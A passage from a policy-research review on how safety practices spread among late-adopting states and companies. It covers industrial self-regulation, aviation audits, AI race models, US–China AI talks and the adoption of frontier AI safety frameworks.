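Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that the cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have joined. They rely mainly on two cases. From 1848, the year of the first American women's rights convention, to 1930, twenty countries gave women the vote, roughly one every four years. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, many of them without a strong suffrage movement at home. In the other case, about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

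Finnemore and Sikkink recognise that two cases are weak evidence for a threshold, and say nobody has yet explained why norms tip or how to predict it. Any S-shaped curve has a steep part, so someone who looks for a turning point afterwards will find one. Some of the countries that adopted women's suffrage later were also newly independent, and wrote it into their first constitutions without having to overturn an older rule.

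Which states adopt a norm matters as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. Britain and France, which both made landmines, were critical in that sense, while a country that had never made or used them was not. But the cascade happened even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine ban. If only a few states can build a dangerous technology, a hundred others signing a treaty would do little to reduce the danger directly, although it might embarrass the states that can build it.

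Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the threat from Russia. They had been full members, and some had destroyed large stocks of mines. A norm can hold for years among states that expect no war, then fail when a neighbour invades another country. A newcomer that does not need the leader's market may still care about its reputation, but it has one less reason to stay when membership becomes burdensome.

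### Why organisations adopt practices on paper

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why so many organisations have departments and procedures that hardly affect their daily work. They argued that society expects a proper hospital, school or company to have certain parts. An organisation that has them gains trust, money and protection from charges of negligence, whether or not those parts make it work better. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, so managers resort to decoupling, or adoption on paper, in which they keep the structure for show and let staff work in their own way.

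A gap between an organisation's formal rules and its actual work need not involve cynicism. Staff often work hard and coordinate informally to make up for rules that don't fit. Close inspection would make the gap public, so Meyer and Rowan predict that the organisation will keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a ceremony. They add that outsiders such as accreditors and trustees tend to go along with this because it is easier to accept a certificate than to examine the work behind it.

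They expect the gap between announced and actual practice to be smallest where customers can judge the product for themselves. If a factory's bolts snap, the buyer will find out, however good the paperwork. The gap should be largest for safeguards against rare disasters, because a worthless safeguard and an excellent one look the same until something goes wrong. A newcomer outside the leader's market has less reason to announce practices it doesn't follow. It may announce fewer practices than an exporter would, and those it does announce may be better evidence of what it does. That holds only if it has no domestic audience to impress, and most governments and companies have one.

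### The skill needed to use outside knowledge

An organisation may want to adopt a practice but be unable to carry it out. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it. The paper argues that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. It cites an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who didn't, partly because they understood what the concepts were for.

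A company needs more than one expert to make use of foreign research, because a specialist who follows it has to explain it to colleagues, and they need some background to understand the explanation. A company also cannot simply buy this ability by hiring people or consultants, because newcomers take a long time to learn how the organisation works and whom to ask, and much of that knowledge is tacit. Cohen and Levinthal conclude that research spending produces new discoveries and also makes a company better at understanding other people's.

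A firm that does not invest early in a fast-moving field can suffer what Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. Without that early investment, it does not see why a new development matters, so it still does not invest, and by the time the importance is obvious, catching up costs more. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar problem when it heard about American portable pumps and treated the information as relevant only to aircraft crashes.

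The theory is about commercial innovation, and applying it to safety is an extension. It predicts that a newcomer with its own safety researchers will get far more out of a published method than one without them. The theory doesn't rely on markets, so this prediction is the same whether or not the newcomer sells abroad. Building the dangerous technology also provides some of the skill needed to use such a method, but not the knowledge of biology that some AI tests require.

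### Chemical companies that regulated themselves

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies found that the public blamed all of them, and in 1989 their trade association created Responsible Care, a programme with six codes and more than 100 management practices. Every member had to join. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply.

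King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the programme to test whether shame, shared values and good advice are enough. They used toxic emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. To account for differences in toxicity, they gave more weight to chemicals that companies must report after smaller spills, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then calculated the normal emissions for a plant's size and sector, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

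Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, had well-known names or polluted more than was typical for their sector. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster. Lenox later said that members had improved more slowly than the rest of the industry and called this "a black eye for the chemical industry", according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

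Companies chose whether to join, which weakened the comparison. If those that joined were the ones that found pollution hardest to reduce, they could compare badly even if the programme had helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that would make a company more likely to join without directly affecting the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, which might make Dow more likely to join but would not directly affect emissions from its Louisiana plant. If the Louisiana plant's emissions then changed, the programme would be the likely reason.

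By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so joining offset about four years of that decline. The earlier draft, with fewer plants, had found either no effect on pollution intensity or a rise of 7 to 9 per cent, depending on the calculation. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average. Pollution may have risen because membership reassured regulators and activists, who then put less pressure on the company. Alternatively, members may have counted their emissions more thoroughly, since companies report these figures themselves.

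The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years using two methods, and both indicated that membership reduced accidents. The first estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 per cent. The second, which paired members with similar non-members, gave a fall of only 0.66 per 100. The larger estimate also looks shaky because the study estimates a fall of 5.75 per 100 in the accidents that the codes were most directly meant to prevent. That is more than the fall in all accidents, which is hardly possible unless other kinds of accident became more common.

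The two results are consistent if companies respond to who gets hurt. An explosion wrecks the owner's plant and kills its workers, while a slow leak of toxic chemicals mostly harms the neighbours. Without an outside check, a newcomer would then keep only the safety practices that protect it, whether or not it sold abroad.

Since 2005, Responsible Care has required all participants to get certification from an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

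### ISO 14001 and who pays the auditor

ISO 14001 had outside auditors from the beginning. The International Organization for Standardization published this environmental standard in 1996 for any kind of organisation in any country. Like Responsible Care, it prescribes a way of managing and sets no limit on pollution. A factory has to write a policy, set targets, train its staff and check the results, and an auditor then decides whether to certify it.

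The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski followed the spread of certification through 108 countries over seven years. Certification was more common in countries whose main export customers had also adopted it. A high volume of trade was not enough to spread the standard, because a country that sold mostly to places without it had little reason to adopt it. This predicts that a newcomer that doesn't sell to the leader's market will adopt the practice late or not at all, unless its other customers ask for it.

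In a 2005 study of more than 3,000 American facilities with large air emissions, Prakash and Potoski also found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than the others, even after allowing for past performance and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join. The most obvious difference between certification and the early Responsible Care programme is the outside audit. But the US Environmental Protection Agency monitored all these facilities, so the study provides little evidence about how well certification works where the state is weak.

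Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed Chinese companies certified under ISO 9000, a quality management standard, and published the results in 2006. Some companies used the standard in their daily work, while others mainly displayed the certificate. How seriously a company took the standard depended on whether its customers cared about compliance, monitored it and seemed likely to punish lapses.

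The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting factories to hire private auditors, whom the factories chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator and reported it in 2013. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported many factories as just below the legal limit when their emissions were actually above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

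This is one of the more encouraging findings for late adopters with weak institutions. Gujarat needed a regulator that wanted accurate information, and factories had reason to fear what the regulator would do with it. The state did not need a new law or better auditors, and no foreign buyer took part.

### Aviation: inspecting the inspectors

Airlines are the best test of whether outsiders can strengthen another country's institutions. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The United States had assumed that foreign governments supervised their airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began checking whether they did.

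The FAA rates each country's aviation regulator, not its airlines. Inspectors check whether the country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified staff, and a working system for licensing and inspecting airlines. If the country fails, its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States under closer watch but may not add new ones, and American airlines may not sell seats on their flights. Even a well-run airline loses business when its regulator fails, so it has a reason to lobby for a better one.

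In 1999 ICAO made its own audits compulsory for all member states, including those whose airlines never fly to America. ICAO can publish the results and warn other governments of a serious problem, but it can't close anyone's airspace. The European Union went further in March 2006, when it published a list of more than 90 airlines it had banned from its airports. About half were from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The EU can ban a single airline or every airline from a country whose regulator it distrusts.

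After two fatal crashes in Indonesia in early 2007, the FAA lowered the country's safety rating and the EU banned all its airlines. Indonesia passed a new aviation law in 2009, and that July the EU readmitted the national carrier, Garuda, and three other airlines. The United States restored Indonesia's rating in 2016, and the EU lifted the last of its bans in 2018. By then Indonesia's score in ICAO's audits had risen to about 80 per cent, above the world average. The threat of lost access seems to have made a government with weak oversight write laws and train inspectors, and keep doing so for a decade.

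There is good evidence that losing access improves regulators, but the evidence that it saves lives is suggestive at best. Flying became safer almost everywhere in these years, partly because aircraft improved. Countries also tend to lose their rating after a bad run, which is usually followed by a better one even if nobody does anything. And crashes are so rare that a single country's record is weak evidence. A country with 200,000 flights a year and two fatal crashes per million flights would average two crashes every five years. Better oversight that halved the risk would reduce this to one, but even without any improvement, the country would have one crash or none in about 40 per cent of five-year periods.

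The Congolese airlines were still on the EU's list of banned airlines in 2025, 19 years after the first ban. Most of them had never flown to Europe and had no plans to, and the country had more urgent problems than reforming its aviation authority. The ban protects European passengers but has done little for Congolese passengers. This is the most direct evidence here about newcomers that do not need the leader's market, although Congo's poverty and wars would have made reform difficult anyway.

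### When a large market pulls standards up

The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that free trade can lead countries to tighten their rules, which he called the California effect. Many people had expected trade to start a race to the bottom, in which countries relax their rules to attract business. California has long had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and its car market is too big for manufacturers to ignore. Once manufacturers had designed cars for California, they had less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere, and the federal government repeatedly raised national standards towards California's.

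The effect can cross borders. In the 1980s German carmakers already sold cars with catalytic converters in the United States, so they could accept strict limits in Europe more easily than French and Italian makers of small cars, for whom the converters were a large extra cost. Some companies that had met the rule in order to export now had an interest in the same rule at home, where it would burden their rivals more, and this gave the standard a domestic lobby.

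The pull of trade is weak when a rule covers how a product is made rather than the product itself. Port inspectors can measure a car's exhaust, but they can't see whether the factory polluted a river. In a 2009 study of 90 developing countries, Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash found that countries exporting to places with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws themselves, but the link with how they actually treated workers was weaker. On the scale used here, trade did more to get practices announced than to get them carried out.

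It also fails when a company can cheaply make two versions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford added this condition in 2012, when she described the EU's similar influence as the Brussels effect. A chemical company may find it cheaper to make one formula for the whole world, but a software provider can often turn a feature on for customers in one region only. That could limit the reach of rules such as the EU's AI Act, at least for filters and monitors. Testing a model before release is harder to limit to one market, because a company that has tested it for one market already knows the result.

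Finally, the exporter has to want foreign customers. A company with a large enough market at home can decline to meet foreign rules, and if that market keeps growing, foreign companies may start adapting to its rules instead. A military that builds a system for its own use has no export customers to lose, so Vogel's argument is no reason to expect it to adopt foreign safeguards.

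## 2013 to 2026: rival and late-coming states in AI

When a state builds AI for its own army or intelligence service, its choice of safeguards depends mostly on what it hopes to gain and what it fears from rivals. Since 2013 researchers have built several mathematical models of that choice. They did not fit the models to data, so the results mainly show which conclusions follow from which assumptions. Governments have signed declarations, founded testing institutes and held talks.

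### How being behind changes the safety a team chooses

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on "enmity", which runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

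Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1. Each knows its own capability but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Each team then does best by setting its safety at half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which gives it a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 4 per cent chance of winning without a disaster. Raising its safety to 0.3 would reduce those chances to 10 per cent and 3 per cent. Lowering its safety to 0.1 would also reduce its chance of winning safely to 3 per cent. A team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8 and has a 64 per cent chance of winning safely.

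The weaker team is therefore far more reckless, but it does damage only if it wins, which it can do only against a still weaker rival. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk of disaster in this example is 33 per cent. It falls to 19 per cent with an enmity of 0.5 and rises to 67 per cent with five teams and full enmity. However, extra teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than skimping on safety.

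The result changes if both teams know each other's capability. The leader then needs only enough speed to stay ahead, so in this example it sets its safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. The risk of disaster rises to 42 per cent. A laggard can therefore cause a disaster without building anything, because the leader cuts its own precautions to stay ahead.

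In this example, both teams choose full safety if they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information makes the race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) qualify this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which also models states that trade safety for performance. A state that learns about its rival may find that it is far ahead or far behind, in which case it competes less, or that the race is close, in which case it cuts safety drastically. They find that public information is usually less dangerous than private information.

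The 2013 model assumes that each added unit of safety slows development by the same amount. That may be roughly true of two months of testing before a launch, but not of a filter that is quick to add. The model also assumes a single winner and a single moment of danger, whereas many companies and states already use powerful AI.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, adds the option of waiting to understand the technology better, which teams in the first model do not have. Two states gain knowledge over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning the race, but it also carries a greater risk of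 a disaster, which would hurt the two of them.

A modest improvement in safety can increase the total risk by leading states to use AI they would otherwise have left alone. In one calculation with fairly low enmity, the leader and the laggard both hold back if each use of their most powerful AI carries a risk above about 20 per cent, but both use it immediately if the risk is below about 17 per cent. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make each use safer but increase the total risk. A large enough improvement still lowers the total risk, as does almost any improvement when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would have used the dangerous version anyway.

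This is one of the arguments against giving Pakistan weapon locks, but here it applies only to a state that is holding back because it fears an accident. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a safety method until it works well, or concentrate on making a weaker version of the technology safe so that states choose it.

The paper's other main result is that the danger depends on how far behind the laggard is. A state that is far behind does best to wait, because it would probably lose even if it cut corners. A state that is moderately far behind may cut corners if it hates the prospect of losing and its cruder technology has a fair chance of working. If it then catches up, it becomes more careful, because its greater knowledge lets it get the same performance at less risk. A close race can therefore be safer than one with what the paper calls a "capable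 but frustrated" laggard. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, however, catching up adds to the danger.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- A disaster is worse for each state than losing the race.
- A state that waits may eventually learn to use the technology without any risk, although the results were similar when the researchers removed this assumption.
- Progress costs nothing and comes at a fixed rate.
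- When several outcomes are possible, the states settle on the least dangerous one.

The first assumption may fail in practice. A government that expects a rival's victory to end its rule might prefer to risk a disaster.

A laggard might also try to stop the leader. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that rivals may be more likely to take extreme preventive action if they see American AI as a severe enough threat. They suggest that the United States could reduce this danger by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. In the two race models, this would correspond to lowering enmity, which never increases the risk.

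### Trading knowledge for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022) ask in *The IAEA Solution* whether a leader could persuade a laggard to leave the race by giving it technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

In the model, ordinary discoveries bring steady benefits, and one unknown future discovery brings a decisive advantage. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both sides. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently.

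The bargain sometimes works only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather race because it might win. With a gap of three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries because the laggard no longer threatens it. Higher stakes can help the bargain hold. When Stafford and Trager made losing less harmful in this example, the bargain failed at every gap because the leader had too little to fear from a race.

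Sharing knowledge can persuade a laggard to stop racing when offering money would fail. Under a cash deal, the leader pulls further ahead each year until it no longer needs to pay, and a laggard that foresees this will not agree. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal. Only under some conditions can the deal survive when one side cannot see what the other is doing.

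The model assumes that a discovery the leader has already tested carries no further risk for the laggard. This seems doubtful, because operators who bought a tested reactor design still had to learn how to run it. The laggard must also accept that its rival will get the decisive technology first. A small state on good terms with the leader might agree to that, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States doing so. The United States has sought to limit China's access to AI technology since October 2022, when it restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips.

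### A lock for AI

In 2020, Jason Matheny called for a "PAL for AI", borrowing the name of the lock used on nuclear weapons. He had founded CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, and sat on the US National Security Commission on AI. In an interview that August, he discussed AI safety together with export controls and the difficulty of protecting algorithms (CSET, *Eye on AI*, 2020).

The commission's 2021 final report made a similar proposal for weapons. Its chapter summary, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, recommends standard features that would stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming an autonomous weapon. It also urges talks with Russia and China in which American officials would stress the need for rigorous testing.

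The comparison with a warhead lock is close for an armed drone. A headquarters could hold a code that the drone needs in order to attack, and a government would want this control for its own reasons. The comparison is much weaker for a general AI model. A lock prevents unauthorised use, but many of the feared accidents begin with an authorised operator whose system does something unexpected. A state that steals or downloads a model may also be able to remove a software lock, which is much harder to do with the later warhead locks.

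The commission found "little evidence" that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures for their autonomous weapons. That finding is weak evidence that they had none, because armies seldom publish such procedures. The commission also acknowledged that nobody could yet verify an arms control agreement on AI weapons.

### What rivals can share without handing over capability

Many AI safety methods also improve the AI itself, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the explosion any larger. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can teach it to follow American values or Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train it to do so. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient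 designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips.

RAND recommends discussing how to manage risk with China but leaving out most technical methods. Suitable subjects include the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous, if-then commitments, and incident reporting. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations in force at the time required some form of it. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American methods anyway, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter.

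It also recommends meeting Chinese experts early, so that they trust their American colleagues by the time something urgent comes up. It attributes the sharing of weapon locks with the Soviet Union partly to such earlier contact. That explanation fits the TOBOS project with Russia better than it fits the 1960s, when American and Soviet scientists hardly trusted each other.

Three months later, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined the technical side in more detail. For each of four areas, they asked whether working together would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm. Their results are as follows.

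| Area | Example | Main concern | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security, or a partner may plant a flaw that lets it cheat | Less challenging |
| Protocols: agreed procedures | A common definition of an AI incident | States may shape the standard to suit their own companies | Less challenging |
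| Infrastructure: shared tools and computers | A joint research cluster | A partner may use it to build more powerful or harmful systems | More challenging |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do | Joint tests of hacking skills | Methods that bring out a model's full ability may help a rival improve its own | More challenging |

The verdicts are relative, and Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against work on infrastructure or evaluations. They point to parts of both that carry less risk, such as general testing software and tests for false or biased answers. But some verification methods would require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips.

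The knowledge a late adopter most needs is hard to share. An agreed protocol helps a country learn what a safety practice requires and announce the practice. But to carry it out, the country's testers must be able to tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and governments are most secretive about the knowledge needed to judge that. Ding found a similar difficulty with complex nuclear safeguards.

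American and Chinese researchers have some trust to build on. They write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. Even so, most American safety papers have no foreign author.

### Declarations on military AI and the safety institutes

The United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024 nearly sixty states had endorsed it, but China, Russia and India had not. The declaration isn't binding and provides for no inspections. Its first version also called for human control over decisions to use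 nuclear weapons, but the version that other states joined in November 2023 left this out.

So the declaration lacks two of the states that Finnemore and Sikkink would call critical. American support for such texts has also weakened. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of principles, but the United States and China did not. The lack of an American endorsement makes it harder for American diplomats to ask latecomers for a public promise, though it does not show that American officers have stopped testing their systems.

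The safety institutes do more practical work. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and a year later an international network of institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In their first joint exercise, members tested a model with software built by the British institute and a Singaporean foundation. Later exercises covered more languages, as well as AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

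Joint testing suits late adopters because their staff pick up tacit knowledge by working beside experienced people. But the founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes included only one African country and none from South Asia or the Gulf. The institutes mostly needed developers' consent to test unreleased models and had no power to stop a release.

In 2025 two of the network's founders dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the United States' became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network dropped the word from its own name at the end of that year. The new names reflected a stronger interest in national security and competitiveness, but the testing continued.

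### What the United States and China have put in writing

In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the United States state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The United States made such a statement in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. American and Chinese officials first met for government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

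Both governments included the Lima commitment in their written accounts of the meeting, although the presidents signed no treaty and set up no way to check compliance. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, treats it as evidence of a growing international consensus. Bucknall and colleagues describe it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems, which is broader than the commitment in the American account. A state could honour the commitment and still use AI to detect incoming missiles, as the commission thought the United States should.

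China has announced that it will keep weapons launches under human control, but whether it does so is unknown. It has good reason to, because a system that could fire by itself would take control away from the Chinese leadership. Like the early weapon locks, the commitment is simple to explain and useful to whoever adopts it. A state also gives up little by making it as long as neither side wants an automatic launch system.

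The 2026 talks covered more topics than earlier ones but produced less in writing. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be very useful if an AI system from one country broke into computers in the other, because officials could quickly say that nobody had ordered an attack. It will work only if someone is ready to answer and has permission to admit a mistake.

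Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that it found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks.

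Bessent's version would cover far more than the Lima commitment, since armies use AI to choose targets, plan supplies and defend ships against missiles that arrive within seconds. Without a written text, neither army knows what counts as human involvement, such as whether it is enough for an officer to approve a hundred targets an hour. China has not publicly confirmed the November understanding in Bessent's terms, so until the governments write it down, it is weaker than an ordinary announcement.

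### The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India

The race models describe a laggard that wants to beat the leader. Most late-coming states have more modest goals, such as income, prestige, AI models that work in their own languages, and less dependence on foreign companies. The race models would predict little corner-cutting from these states, because their enmity towards the leader is low. But enmity varies between pairs of countries. India is unlikely to abandon a safeguard to beat the United States, but it might do so in a military contest with Pakistan or China.

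The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and wants AI to provide income as the world uses less oil. In 2023 a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released its Falcon models with open weights. The institute and the Emirati company G42 signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and G42 published a safety framework early in 2025. The country has a university devoted to AI, so it has people who could learn to run difficult tests.

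Up to the end of 2025, at least, the United Arab Emirates had no independent AI regulator with the power to stop a release, although it had created a nuclear regulator before building its first reactor. In 2009 it gave up uranium enrichment in an agreement that opened the way to American nuclear technology, much as in the bargain Stafford and Trager describe. No seller of AI chips asked for a comparable regulator, so the contrast probably has little to do with national attitudes to safety.

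The United States can influence late adopters by setting conditions on the chips it supplies. Such conditions can change what a government does, as the European Union showed when it made reactor closures a condition of entry. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to G42, and the same number to the Saudi company Humain. The conditions it announced covered security and reporting, mainly to protect its own technology. It announced none on testing models for dangerous abilities.

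Saudi Arabia has similar motives and even more money. Its sovereign wealth fund launched the AI company Humain in May 2025. A Saudi official who wanted to delay a Humain model would have to challenge a company chaired by the crown prince, the country's most powerful man. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, founded in 2019, promotes the industry, has developed an Arabic language model, publishes voluntary ethics principles and enforces the data protection law. It therefore combines promotion with oversight, as Japan's nuclear ministry did before Fukushima.

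India has far more engineers than either Gulf state and a less centralised government. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry told platforms to get permission before offering untested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups objected, and two weeks later the ministry dropped the requirement before anyone could carry it out. Guidelines of November 2025 relied on existing laws and did not propose a new one for AI.

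In January 2025 the Indian government announced an AI safety institute that would spread its work among universities and other partners. This makes good use of scarce specialists, but academics have less access to company secrets than a government laboratory does. The defence ministry had already issued a framework in October 2024 for evaluating whether military AI is reliable and secure. India had not endorsed the American declaration, so anyone relying on the list of signatories would have missed this step. The framework will matter only if units follow it in the field, and the BrahMos accident suggests they may not.

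### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Much thinking about rival states in AI borrows from nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI. Researchers repeatedly noted the same differences between the two technologies. AI is software, which is harder to find and count than nuclear material. It changes faster than institutions can respond, private companies do most of the work, and states do not agree about its danger as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

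Ownership is among the more important of these differences for the spread of safeguards. When Kennedy ordered locks for weapons in Europe, the government owned every weapon. A government that wants a safeguard on AI usually has to persuade or compel a company whose customers may dislike the safeguard. The wish for control also helped locks spread, but with AI the state may fear losing control of a model while the company that owns it fears losing sales.

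Verification is easier than the contrast between software and uranium suggests, because advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Some of the works in the review propose tracking them. But chips do not emit radiation that inspectors could detect, and once a developer has trained a model, someone can copy it to another country without moving any chips, which has no nuclear equivalent.

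Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows what will not work. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. According to one work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A Chinese official might suspect the same of a safety agreement that preserved the current ranking of AI powers.

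AI changes faster than weapons did, and this difference is the hardest to overcome. The United States took decades to improve its weapon locks, but the weapons changed slowly enough that the work stayed useful. An AI testing institute that needs three years to hire and train its staff may open with methods designed for models no longer in use.

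## 2023 to 2026: safety frameworks spread among AI companies

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea earlier that year. Anthropic sorted models by level of danger and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. All three texts were public, so later developers could easily copy the wording.

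### Twelve companies in seventeen months

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a framework with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

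The signatories had promised to publish their safety frameworks in time for the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Seven of them published their first framework between 3 and 17 February. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, counted at least 12 companies with frameworks by November 2025, with over half of the frameworks announced that year.

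The dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected the public versions of all twelve frameworks. The third column counts how many of nine common elements each framework contained, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The last column gives the overall score from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

| Company | First framework | Common elements, of nine | Score |
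|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 9 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 9 | 20% |
| NAVER (South Korea) | 17 June 2024 | 5 | 10% |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | 7 | 11% |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 9 | 21% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 6 February 2025 | 9 | 24% |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | 8 | 18% |
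| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | 6 | 16% |
| Cohere (Canada) | 11 February 2025 | 4 | 8% |
| NVIDIA | 17 February 2025 | 5 | 16% |

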